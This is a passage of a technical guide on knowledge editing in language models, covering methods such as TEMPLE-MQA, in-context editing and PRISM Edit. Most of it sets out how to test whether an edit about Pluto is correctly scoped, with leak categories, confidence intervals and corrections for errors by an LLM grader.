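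*Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* did test this. Its system, TEMPLE-MQA, extracts the dates from a question and discards facts from other periods before comparing the question's meaning with the remaining facts. With GPT-J, it answered 97.25% of AToKe's historical questions correctly, compared with 48.19% and 62.49% for two systems that searched undated text. The store contained both old and new facts, so this result measures how well the system looks facts up rather than what the model remembers. On another dataset, where the store had no matching old facts, TEMPLE-MQA with GPT-3.5 answered only 33% of historical questions correctly.

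Its date rule would also need changing for general use. As published, it keeps a fact only if the fact's whole period falls within the period in the question. This suits AToKe, which asks, for example, who was president from 2009 to 2017, but for a question about 1990 the rule would exclude "Pluto is a planet, 1930 to 2006". It would need to check whether the two periods overlap instead. The method also needs an explicit date in the question, so the researchers didn't test questions such as "Who was the previous president?"

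Retrieval remains a weak point in newer systems. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) traced why changes to the software that manages a model's stored memories made correct answers wrong. After one change, the relevant memory no longer reached the model for 15 of the 21 newly wrong answers. After another, the same was true for 45 of 60. In a third case, a near-duplicate of the right memory changed the answer to a question about how someone felt on a particular day in 2022. A store that holds both the old and new facts about Pluto will contain many near-duplicates, so an engineer should repeat the framed questions whenever the retrieval settings change.

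### Showing the model what to keep

*In-context editing* puts the new fact in the prompt with examples of how to use it. In the standard version, IKE, COPY examples state a new fact, UPDATE examples reword the question, and RETAIN examples show a neighbouring fact that stays the same. An engineer can use this method without access to the model's weights and can undo the edit immediately, but the examples take up space in every prompt.

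Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to choose the examples and their order. Their method, MO-IKE, uses reinforcement learning, which favours choices that earn a higher reward. The reward is

`E − λp · P − λr · R`

where E is 1 if the edit works, P is 1 if it fails on a paraphrase, and R is 1 if the model gets a neighbouring fact wrong. The λs set the size of the penalties. An earlier method, DR-IKE, rewarded only successful edits, and it learned to throw out the RETAIN examples because they made edits less likely to work.

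| Llama 3.2 3B on CounterFact (%) | Edited question | Paraphrase | Neighbouring fact kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 78.0 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| DR-IKE | 85.0 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| MO-IKE | 92.0 | 79.0 | 57.7 |

MO-IKE improved all three scores, but the model still preferred the new answer for about four in ten neighbouring facts. On zsRE, it kept only 22% of neighbouring facts. The researchers tested models with at most 8 billion weights, and larger models may follow the examples much better.

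The RETAIN examples in these tests were about other subjects. For Pluto, an engineer could add the RETAIN examples "In 1990, astronomers classified Pluto as a planet" and "Tombaugh thought that Pluto was a planet", and train the example-chooser with a penalty for wrong answers to framed questions. Nobody appears to have tested this. DR-IKE's results suggest that without such a penalty, the example-chooser would learn to drop these examples too.

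### Adding framed questions to the training objective

If the edit has to be in the weights, the engineer can train on the framed questions directly:

`L = w₁·L_plain + w₂·L_dated + w₃·L_belief + w₄·L_fiction + penalties`

As in PRISM Edit's objective, each L measures how badly the model predicts the right answers to one kind of question. Each w sets how much that kind counts. For Pluto, the belief term would reward "planet" after "Tombaugh considered Pluto to be a", and the fiction term would reward "ninth planet" in a question about "The Whisperer in Darkness". An engineer could use this loss to find a value for a locate-and-edit method or to finetune the whole model.

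Researchers have tested only the dated one of the three framed terms, in PRISM Edit. Huang and colleagues say the same approach could probably extend to other kinds of context, but leave that to future work. They also tested only one old answer and one new answer per fact. Editing with the loss can still be fast. PRISM Edit took 5.4 seconds per record on Llama 3, compared with 15.1 for AlphaEdit, partly because it handles both answers in a single edit.

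The main risk is that the model learns the wording of the frames and not their meaning. If every belief prompt in training has the answer "planet", the model could learn to write "planet" whenever it sees "considered" or "believed", and would then wrongly say that most astronomers today believe Pluto is a planet. PRISM Edit avoids the simplest form of this problem because its dated prompts include both old and new dates, so the model can't infer the answer just from the presence of a date. For the same reason, the belief term needs some prompts about people who know of the reclassification, and the fiction term needs some stories that mention it.

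The results for dates suggest that wording matters. In a test on 100 real updates with PRISM Edit's chosen weights, accuracy on the new answer fell from 79% to 55% when the researchers reworded the question, and accuracy on the old answer fell from 72% to 54%. AlphaEdit also lost accuracy on reworded questions, so PRISM Edit's loss function may not be the cause. An engineer should hold out some phrasings, believers and stories for testing.

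Extra terms can also compete with each other, as the old and new answers did when Huang and colleagues varied PRISM Edit's weights. Four terms would need more tuning than two.

### Matching the method to the situation

Removing information requires a different method, because a gate leaves the information in the weights. Hartvigsen and colleagues consider it an advantage that users can easily undo GRACE's edits, but this is a serious flaw if the edit was meant to hide someone's address and the developer releases the model's files.

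In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used editing methods to remove facts by making a refusal the new answer. They scored each response by the share of the correct answer's words it contained. On 40 facts that Llama 2 7B had learned in its original training, AlphaEdit lowered this score from 0.82 to 0.08, while the score on facts to be kept was 0.69. With WISE, the scores were 0.28 on the facts to be removed and 0.76 on those to be kept. GRACE removed much less, with a score of 0.65 on the facts to be removed. Gradient ascent scored zero on both sets because it broke the model. Results varied by model, and on Mistral 7B, WISE lowered the score on facts to be kept to 0.13. None of these tests included framed questions.

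The recommendations below follow from this evidence, but for beliefs and fiction they are untested.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One urgent correction | Put the corrected fact in the prompt, say that the old answer was never true, and add examples of framed answers to keep | The model attributes the corrected fact to people who didn't know it |
| Many updates | Use a dated text store that keeps the old facts; if the weights must change, train on dated and undated prompts | The store lacks the old fact, or retrieval returns the wrong entry |
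| A test edit | Train with the extended loss, after deciding whether the falsehood was always true or became true at some date | The model learns the wording of the training frames |
| A removal | Unlearn from the weights, with a retain set that includes the framed answers to keep | The model refuses harmless questions, or still reveals the fact when someone rewords the question |

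## Testing whether an edit is correctly scoped

The usual editing scores don't cover framed questions, and several studies have found that these scores can mislead even on plain ones. Those findings affect how an engineer should write a scope test and count the answers.

### Other facts about the edited subject

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits to test how an edit affects related facts. They used 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 false edits to random subjects and 1,000 false edits to popular ones. These add up to 4,000, although the paper gives a total of 5,000. For each of 54 relations, they wrote rules about which other facts an edit affects. For example, changing who someone's mother is can change who their siblings and aunts are.

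The table shows the six kinds of question for the edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe Prince's sibling. The results are for LLaMA 7B, edited either with ROME or by putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that".

| Example question | Should the answer change? | ROME, recent facts (%) | Prompt, recent facts (%) | ROME, popular subjects (%) | Prompt, popular subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
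| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes | 16.7 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Yes | 47.8 | 74.8 | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes | 50.0 | 85.0 | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Yes | 93.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Who is Prince's sibling, other than Nicholas Carminowe? | No | 97.6 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
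| Who is Prince's mother? | No | 59.3 | 77.9 | 20.6 | 78.0 |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so the last row shows damage caused by the edit. After ROME edited one fact about a popular subject, the model still answered only about a fifth of the questions about that subject's other relations correctly. If an edit to Pluto did similar damage, the model might fail a question about Tombaugh's view of Pluto because it had lost much of its other information about Pluto, rather than because the new answer had leaked.

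The wrong answers help distinguish these cases. In a sample of 200 failures with ROME on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5%, an answer like "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong name or unrelated text in the rest. A test that records only right and wrong would lose this information.

### Questions that mention the old or new answer

Framed questions usually name the edited subject and often contain one of the two answers. Either can affect what an edited model says.

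In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) added one sentence to CounterFact's specificity test. CounterFact checks whether an edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue has changed the model's answers about other French speakers, using prompts such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". Their version, CounterFact+, puts the edited fact first: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". In GPT-J, the added sentence lowered the share of answers about other people that stayed correct from 79% to 33% for ROME edits and from 82% to 40% for MEMIT edits.

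The unedited model's score also fell, from 83% to 63%, so part of the drop comes from the added sentence itself. But the edited models lost about twice as much. The ranking of the methods also changed. A simple form of finetuning, which had tied with ROME and scored below MEMIT on the original test, did best on the new one, at 54%. Asking "Did Tombaugh think that Pluto was a dwarf planet?" may therefore produce more leaks than asking "What did Tombaugh think Pluto was?"

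Mentioning the old answer in a prompt can make an edited model return to it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, used ROME to change the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in Llama 3 8B. The model then completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but went back to Biden when the prompt began "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" AlphaEdit, another editing method, scored 100% for efficacy, yet the old answer returned in 72.5% of cases after a Wikipedia summary about it and in 34.5% after a question like the one about Biden. They had selected cases that were prone to this failure, so the figures don't measure how common it is in general.

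The question "Did Tombaugh believe that Pluto was a planet, or something else?" contains its own right answer, "planet". An edited model could answer correctly because that word triggered the answer it gave before the edit, without taking Tombaugh into account.

### Adding "not" after the subject

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine locate-and-edit methods on prompts where the new answer is wrong. After changing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, they asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that has learned the new fact should not answer "English". They made 2,000 edits per dataset, in batches of 100, and counted how often the model gave exactly the new answer.

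| Llama 3 8B, new answer given (%) | MEMIT, "is" | MEMIT, "is not" | AlphaEdit, "is" | AlphaEdit, "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 95.6 | 73.1 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.2 | 87.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 91.4 | 53.4 |
| WikiCounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 65.4 | 4.2 |

They also edited models with negated statements, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". The models then usually completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English".

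Liu and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly link the subject to the new answer and ignore the words between them. That fits how the methods work, since "not" follows the subject's name here and so can't affect the key. "According to Tombaugh" can't affect the key either when it follows the subject, so their result is the nearest published evidence on such cases.

However, on WikiCounterFact the edited models rarely gave the new answer after "not", so the results don't support the paper's claim that every method collapses on every dataset. Later layers can evidently use the word in some cases. Unedited models may also mishandle "not", so a tester should ask the negated questions before the edit too.

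In a second test, the model judged whether the new statement was true or false. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the new answer for 93.4% of CounterFact edits but called the corresponding statement true only 37.3% of the time, below the 50% or so expected from guessing. An edited model can therefore give one answer to "What did Tombaugh think Pluto was?" and imply another when judging "Tombaugh thought Pluto was a planet", so a good test includes both open and true-or-false questions.

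### Specificity scores that hardly move

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the same group compared the usual specificity scores with a more direct measure of change. This was the share of unrelated questions for which the model's most likely next token was the same before and after editing. They made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT and varied, over a 10,000-fold range, the setting that controls how strongly MEMIT avoids disturbing other facts.

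| Strength of protection | CounterFact, usual score (%) | CounterFact, same top token (%) | zsRE, usual score (%) | zsRE, same top token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 15,000 (the usual setting) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

The usual CounterFact score changed by less than three points throughout. The usual zsRE score rose after editing, even though the model's top token had changed for more than half of the questions at the normal setting.

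This is partly because the datasets' answers often differ from the model's own. The researchers took 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions and found that the unedited Llama 3 agreed with the dataset's answer on only 33%. On the other 67%, it still matched 37.6% of the answer tokens. This happens because the usual score uses *teacher forcing*, in which the test supplies the correct answer up to each token and checks only whether the model predicts the next one. After seeing "Massachusetts", a model may well predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

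The two usual kinds of specificity score also ranked ten editing methods very differently on the two datasets. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.28 and −0.09 for the two specificity scores, compared with 0.98 for efficacy and 0.97 for the top-token measure. A method's specificity rank on one dataset is therefore of little use for predicting its rank on the other.

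The top-token measure suits unrelated questions, where any change is unwelcome. It works less well for framed questions because it can't distinguish a leak from a harmless change of wording, and it would penalize a model for correctly changing its answer about what astronomers think today. It also matches MEMIT's setting closely partly because that setting penalizes change. But the basic idea of comparing the edited model's answers with its own earlier ones, rather than a dataset's, also suits framed questions.

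### Letting the model finish its answer

Teacher forcing also inflates efficacy. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that Llama 2 7B had answered incorrectly. When the model wrote its own answers and another model graded them, the methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with roughly 96% reported in earlier research.

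Much of the difference came from where the test cut off the answer. Earlier tests stopped the model once it had written as many tokens as the expected answer. Letting Llama 3 8B stop by itself lowered MEMIT's success rate from 88.6% to 46.1% and WISE's from 70.0% to 4.6%. One model correctly answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". A framed answer can go wrong in the same way if it begins "Tombaugh thought Pluto was a planet" and ends with his reasons for calling it a dwarf planet.

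Researchers still use teacher forcing, as in *KLOD* (August 2026). *CRANE* (2026) describes a failed edit that teacher forcing missed in a model that reasons about images. The model saw a photograph of the central library of UNAM, the national university of Mexico, with an edit that called it Brasenose College, Oxford. The model scored almost perfectly under teacher forcing, but when it wrote freely, it identified the building as UNAM and explicitly rejected the edit.

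Longer answers reveal further problems. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) asked edited models for one article about the edited subject and another about something closely connected to it. If an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for instance, the second article would be about the Champ de Mars, the Paris park where the tower stands. Editing with ROME lowered the factual consistency of Llama 2 7B's articles about the subject from 3.5 to 1.9 on a seven-point scale. The ratings had little relation to the usual short-answer scores. To test an edit about Pluto, an engineer could ask for a short biography of Tombaugh, which gives the model several chances to confuse his view of Pluto with today's.

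### Seven criteria for a correctly scoped edit

The criteria below are a new synthesis of research on plain, dated, belief and fiction questions. They are not an established standard, and nobody has tested them as a set. The examples use the two Pluto edits, one an update and the other a correction.

| Criterion | Update: Pluto is now a dwarf planet | Correction: Pluto has 0.2% of the Earth's mass |
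|---|---|---|
| The plain answer changes | What kind of object is Pluto? *A dwarf planet* | How massive is Pluto? *About 0.2% of the Earth's mass* |
| Consequences change | How many planets are there? *Eight* | Is Pluto more massive than the Moon? *No* |
| Dated answers follow the reason for the edit | How did astronomers classify Pluto in 1990? *As a planet* | How massive was Pluto in 1931? *About 0.2% of the Earth's mass* |
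| Belief answers follow the believer's evidence | What did Tombaugh think Pluto was? *A planet* | How massive did astronomers in 1931 think Pluto was? *About as massive as the Earth* |
| Stated story content stays | What is Pluto in "The Whisperer in Darkness"? *The ninth planet* | How massive is Pluto in a story that gives it the Earth's mass? *As massive as the Earth* |
| The model still uses supplied context | What does this 1995 textbook page call Pluto? *A planet* | What mass does this 1931 article give? *About the Earth's* |
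| The model can report the old answer | Was Pluto ever officially a planet? *Yes, until 2006* | Did anyone ever think Pluto was as massive as the Earth? *Yes, in the early 1930s* |

Testing the sixth criterion takes two questions per document. After reading the 1995 page, the model should answer "a planet" if asked what the page calls Pluto, but still answer "a dwarf planet" if asked what Pluto is now. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that some edited models would get the second question wrong.

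When testing an edit's consequences, it helps to ask questions that don't name the edited fact. Slocum and colleagues tested implanted claims this way, by asking about a direct result of each claim. The question "Is Pluto more massive than the Moon?" qualifies because it mentions neither mass estimate.

### Writing the questions

The engineer should first write down the purpose of the edit in a sentence or two, including when the new answer became true and, for a counterfactual edit, which nearby facts stay fixed. They should then use this statement to write the expected answers before seeing any output from the edited model. Otherwise, they may be tempted to decide afterwards that a surprising answer was reasonable.

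Each framed question needs a matching plain question that asks for the same kind of answer. For example, "What kind of object is Pluto?" matches "What kind of object did Tombaugh think Pluto was?" because both ask for a category. If one were open-ended and the other required a yes or no, a difference in the results could come from the format. The model should also be allowed the same amount of reasoning on both.

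Testers should also ask each framed question twice, once with the frame before the subject and once with the frame after it, and score the two orders separately.

At least some questions should contain neither the old answer nor the new one. For questions that do, the engineer can add two controls:

- "Tombaugh called Pluto a planet. What do astronomers call it now?"
- "Astronomers now call Pluto a dwarf planet. What did Tombaugh call it?"

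A model that has learned both facts and can tell the contexts apart should get both right, while one that only repeats the category in the prompt will get both wrong.

Every kind of frame also needs questions whose answers should change. For example, the edit should change the answers to the belief question "What does an astronomer who qualified last year think Pluto is?" and the historical question "How did astronomers classify Pluto in 2010?" Without such questions, a model could pass by giving its old answer whenever a question contains "think" or a year, or because the edit hadn't affected it at all.

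A fixed list of test questions will only find problems that its writer thought of. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a complementary approach, which compares two models' text and generates hypotheses about how they differ. In one of its knowledge-editing comparisons, one model described a group of people mainly as film and television performers, while the other routinely described them as political exiles, prisoners or assassination victims.

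### Recording answers before and after

The next step is to ask the unedited model every question. If a framed answer should stay the same, the question counts only if the model answered it correctly. Otherwise the test can't show whether the edit preserved anything. If the answer should change, the question counts only if the model gave the old answer. When the edit corrects an error, the old answer is wrong, so keeping only the questions the model answered correctly would remove the ones the edit is supposed to fix.

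This selection can remove many questions. In RippleEdits, on average 44% of the questions about recent facts remained for LLaMA, compared with 87% of those about popular subjects. The engineer should report how many questions of each kind were removed, because the remaining ones will favour famous people and well-known books. A high score on them is weak evidence of how the edited model handles an obscure astronomer or a new novel.

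Some of the unedited model's correct answers will also have been lucky. If the model's output varies, the engineer should ask the unedited model the selected questions again. If it now gets 77 out of 80 right, about three failures after the edit could be ordinary variation. As a further control, the engineer can edit an unrelated fact with the same method and repeat the test, which shows how much of the loss comes from editing in general.

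After the edit, each answer that should have stayed the same goes into one of three groups:

- *Retained*: the model still gives the right answer, even if the wording is different.
- *Leaked*: the model attributes the new answer to the earlier date, the believer or the story.
- *Otherwise wrong*: the model refuses, gives some third answer, writes nonsense, or disputes the belief when the question was only who held it.

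The answer "Tombaugh thought Pluto was a planet, though astronomers now call it a dwarf planet" counts as retained because it keeps the two views apart. An answer that attributes both views to Tombaugh counts as a leak. Slocum and colleagues left out answers when it was unclear what the model believed, but a test of scope should count these answers as otherwise wrong, because an edit that makes answers vague has done damage.

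Answers that should have changed are classed as *changed*, *unchanged* or *otherwise wrong*. They need a separate score from answers that should have stayed the same. In a combined score, a model that never changes a framed answer could offset its failures on the first set with its successes on the second.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer tests 80 invented updates, restoring the original model before each one. Each update has one belief question whose answer should stay the same, and the model answered all 80 correctly before editing. Afterwards the results are:

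| Belief questions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | 52 | 65% |
| Leaked | 20 | 25% |
| Otherwise wrong | 8 | 10% |

If the engineer had counted only right and wrong answers, the result would have been a 35% failure rate that didn't separate the 20 leaks from the eight other failures. Better separation of contexts might fix the leaks. The other eight failures suggest general damage or excessive refusals, which need a different remedy.

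With 80 questions, the leak rate is also uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range for a proportion, is

`(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)`

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here p is 0.25 and n is 80, so the interval runs from about 17% to 35%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains why the more common formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unsafe for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If no answers leaked, for example, that formula would give an interval of exactly zero to zero.

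The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which is reasonable with one question per edit. Suppose instead that the 80 questions came from 20 edits with four questions each. If one answer about an edit leaks, the others probably will too, so the test provides less information than 80 independent questions would. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers about the same edit, it provides about as much information as 32 independent questions, and the interval widens to roughly 13% to 42%. It's usually better to test more edits than to write more questions about each.

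### A joint score for each edit

An edit is correctly scoped only if it gives the right answer to a plain question and doesn't leak into belief questions. The engineer should therefore also count how many edits pass every test, as researchers have done with old and new answers in temporal tests.

Suppose each of the 80 updates also has a plain question, a framed question that should change and a dated question that should stay the same, all usable under the rules above:

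| Test | Edits that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer changed | 72 | 90% |
| Framed answer changed when it should | 68 | 85% |
| Dated answer retained | 64 | 80% |
| Belief answer retained | 52 | 65% |

The average pass rate is 80%, but that doesn't determine how many edits pass all four tests. If each edit failed at most one test, only 16 edits, or 20%, would pass all four. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, 52 would pass. If the failures were independent, about 32 would pass.

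Meng and colleagues combined efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores with a harmonic mean, which falls more than an ordinary average when one score is low. This doesn't solve the problem, because the harmonic mean uses only the average scores. For the four scores here, it is 79% however the failures are distributed across edits, so the engineer has to check the edits individually.

The joint score becomes stricter with more questions per edit, so it's only comparable between methods tested on the same questions. It should appear alongside the separate scores, which show where the failures are.

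### Using a model as the grader

Reading hundreds of answers takes time, and a keyword search can't grade them reliably because a correct answer about Tombaugh may contain both "planet" and "dwarf planet". Many testers therefore use another language model as the grader. They should give it the question, the expected answer and the answer the edit introduced, and have it identify what the response attributes to the believer, the date or the story. A grader given only the response could misclassify a faithful report as an endorsement, as can happen in unlearning tests. Testers should also withhold which model wrote the response.

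Even a fairly good grader can distort the leak rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction that applies here as

`corrected rate = (f − a) / (c − a)`

where f is the share of answers the grader marks as leaks, c is the share of real leaks it catches, and a is the share of other answers it wrongly marks as leaks. People estimate c and a by labelling a sample of answers themselves.

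Suppose an automated grader found the 20 leaks in the example, and it catches 90% of real leaks but also marks 10% of other answers as leaks. The corrected rate is (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 19%, which is 15 leaks. If the 90% and 10% figures were estimated from 100 real leaks and 100 other answers labelled by hand, Lee and colleagues' interval would run from about 6% to 33%. It is wider than the earlier interval because it includes uncertainty about the grader. With only 80 answers, reading them all would be simpler and more accurate.

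The grader's error rates may also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader's quality as c − a, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that can't tell right from wrong. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 12B. Applying the same correction for grader error to both models could make the better one look clearly worse.

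An edited model may write stranger or more hesitant answers than the original, so hand labels on the original's answers may be a poor guide to the grader's errors on the edited model's answers. The same applies when comparing two editing methods. The hand-labelled sample should include answers from every model being compared, with enough leaks in each model's answers to estimate how many the grader catches.

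### Disputed answers about fiction

Some fiction questions have no agreed answer, such as how many planets there are in a 1950 novel set in 2020. Two people should write the expected answers independently before the test. Questions they still disagree on after discussion should go on a separate list that doesn't affect the score. The engineer can still report how many answers on that list the edit changed, even if nobody can say whether they should have changed.

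The scored questions should be about what the text states or what a character concludes. If the story is well known, the engineer can test whether the unedited model recalls the relevant passage. The model often can't recall a little-known story, so the engineer may have to put the passage in the prompt. The question then tests the use of supplied context. An edited model may pass that kind of test more easily, so the two kinds should be scored separately.

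### Setting a threshold

The acceptable leak rate depends on how much harm a leak does and how often users ask framed questions. If people ask a history tutor 1,000 questions a day about past beliefs, a 25% leak rate means about 250 false answers a day. The same rate might hardly matter in a program that only looks up current company addresses. For an urgent correction to a drug dose, an engineer might accept some wrong answers about what doctors used to believe, but very few wrong answers about the dose.

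The threshold should apply to the upper end of the interval, not to the observed rate. In the example, the engineer can't rule out a leak rate of 35%. A 5% limit would be demanding with 80 questions, because the upper end is 4.6% with no leaks and 6.7% with one. To get the upper end below 1%, the engineer would need at least 381 questions without a leak.

Each criterion needs its own threshold, chosen before the results are in. It also helps to run the same questions with the new fact in the prompt instead of in the weights. If the new fact wrongly changes the answers to 4 of the 80 belief questions when it is in the prompt, but 20 when it is edited into the weights, the engineer has a good reason to use the prompt, even if the edit meets the threshold.
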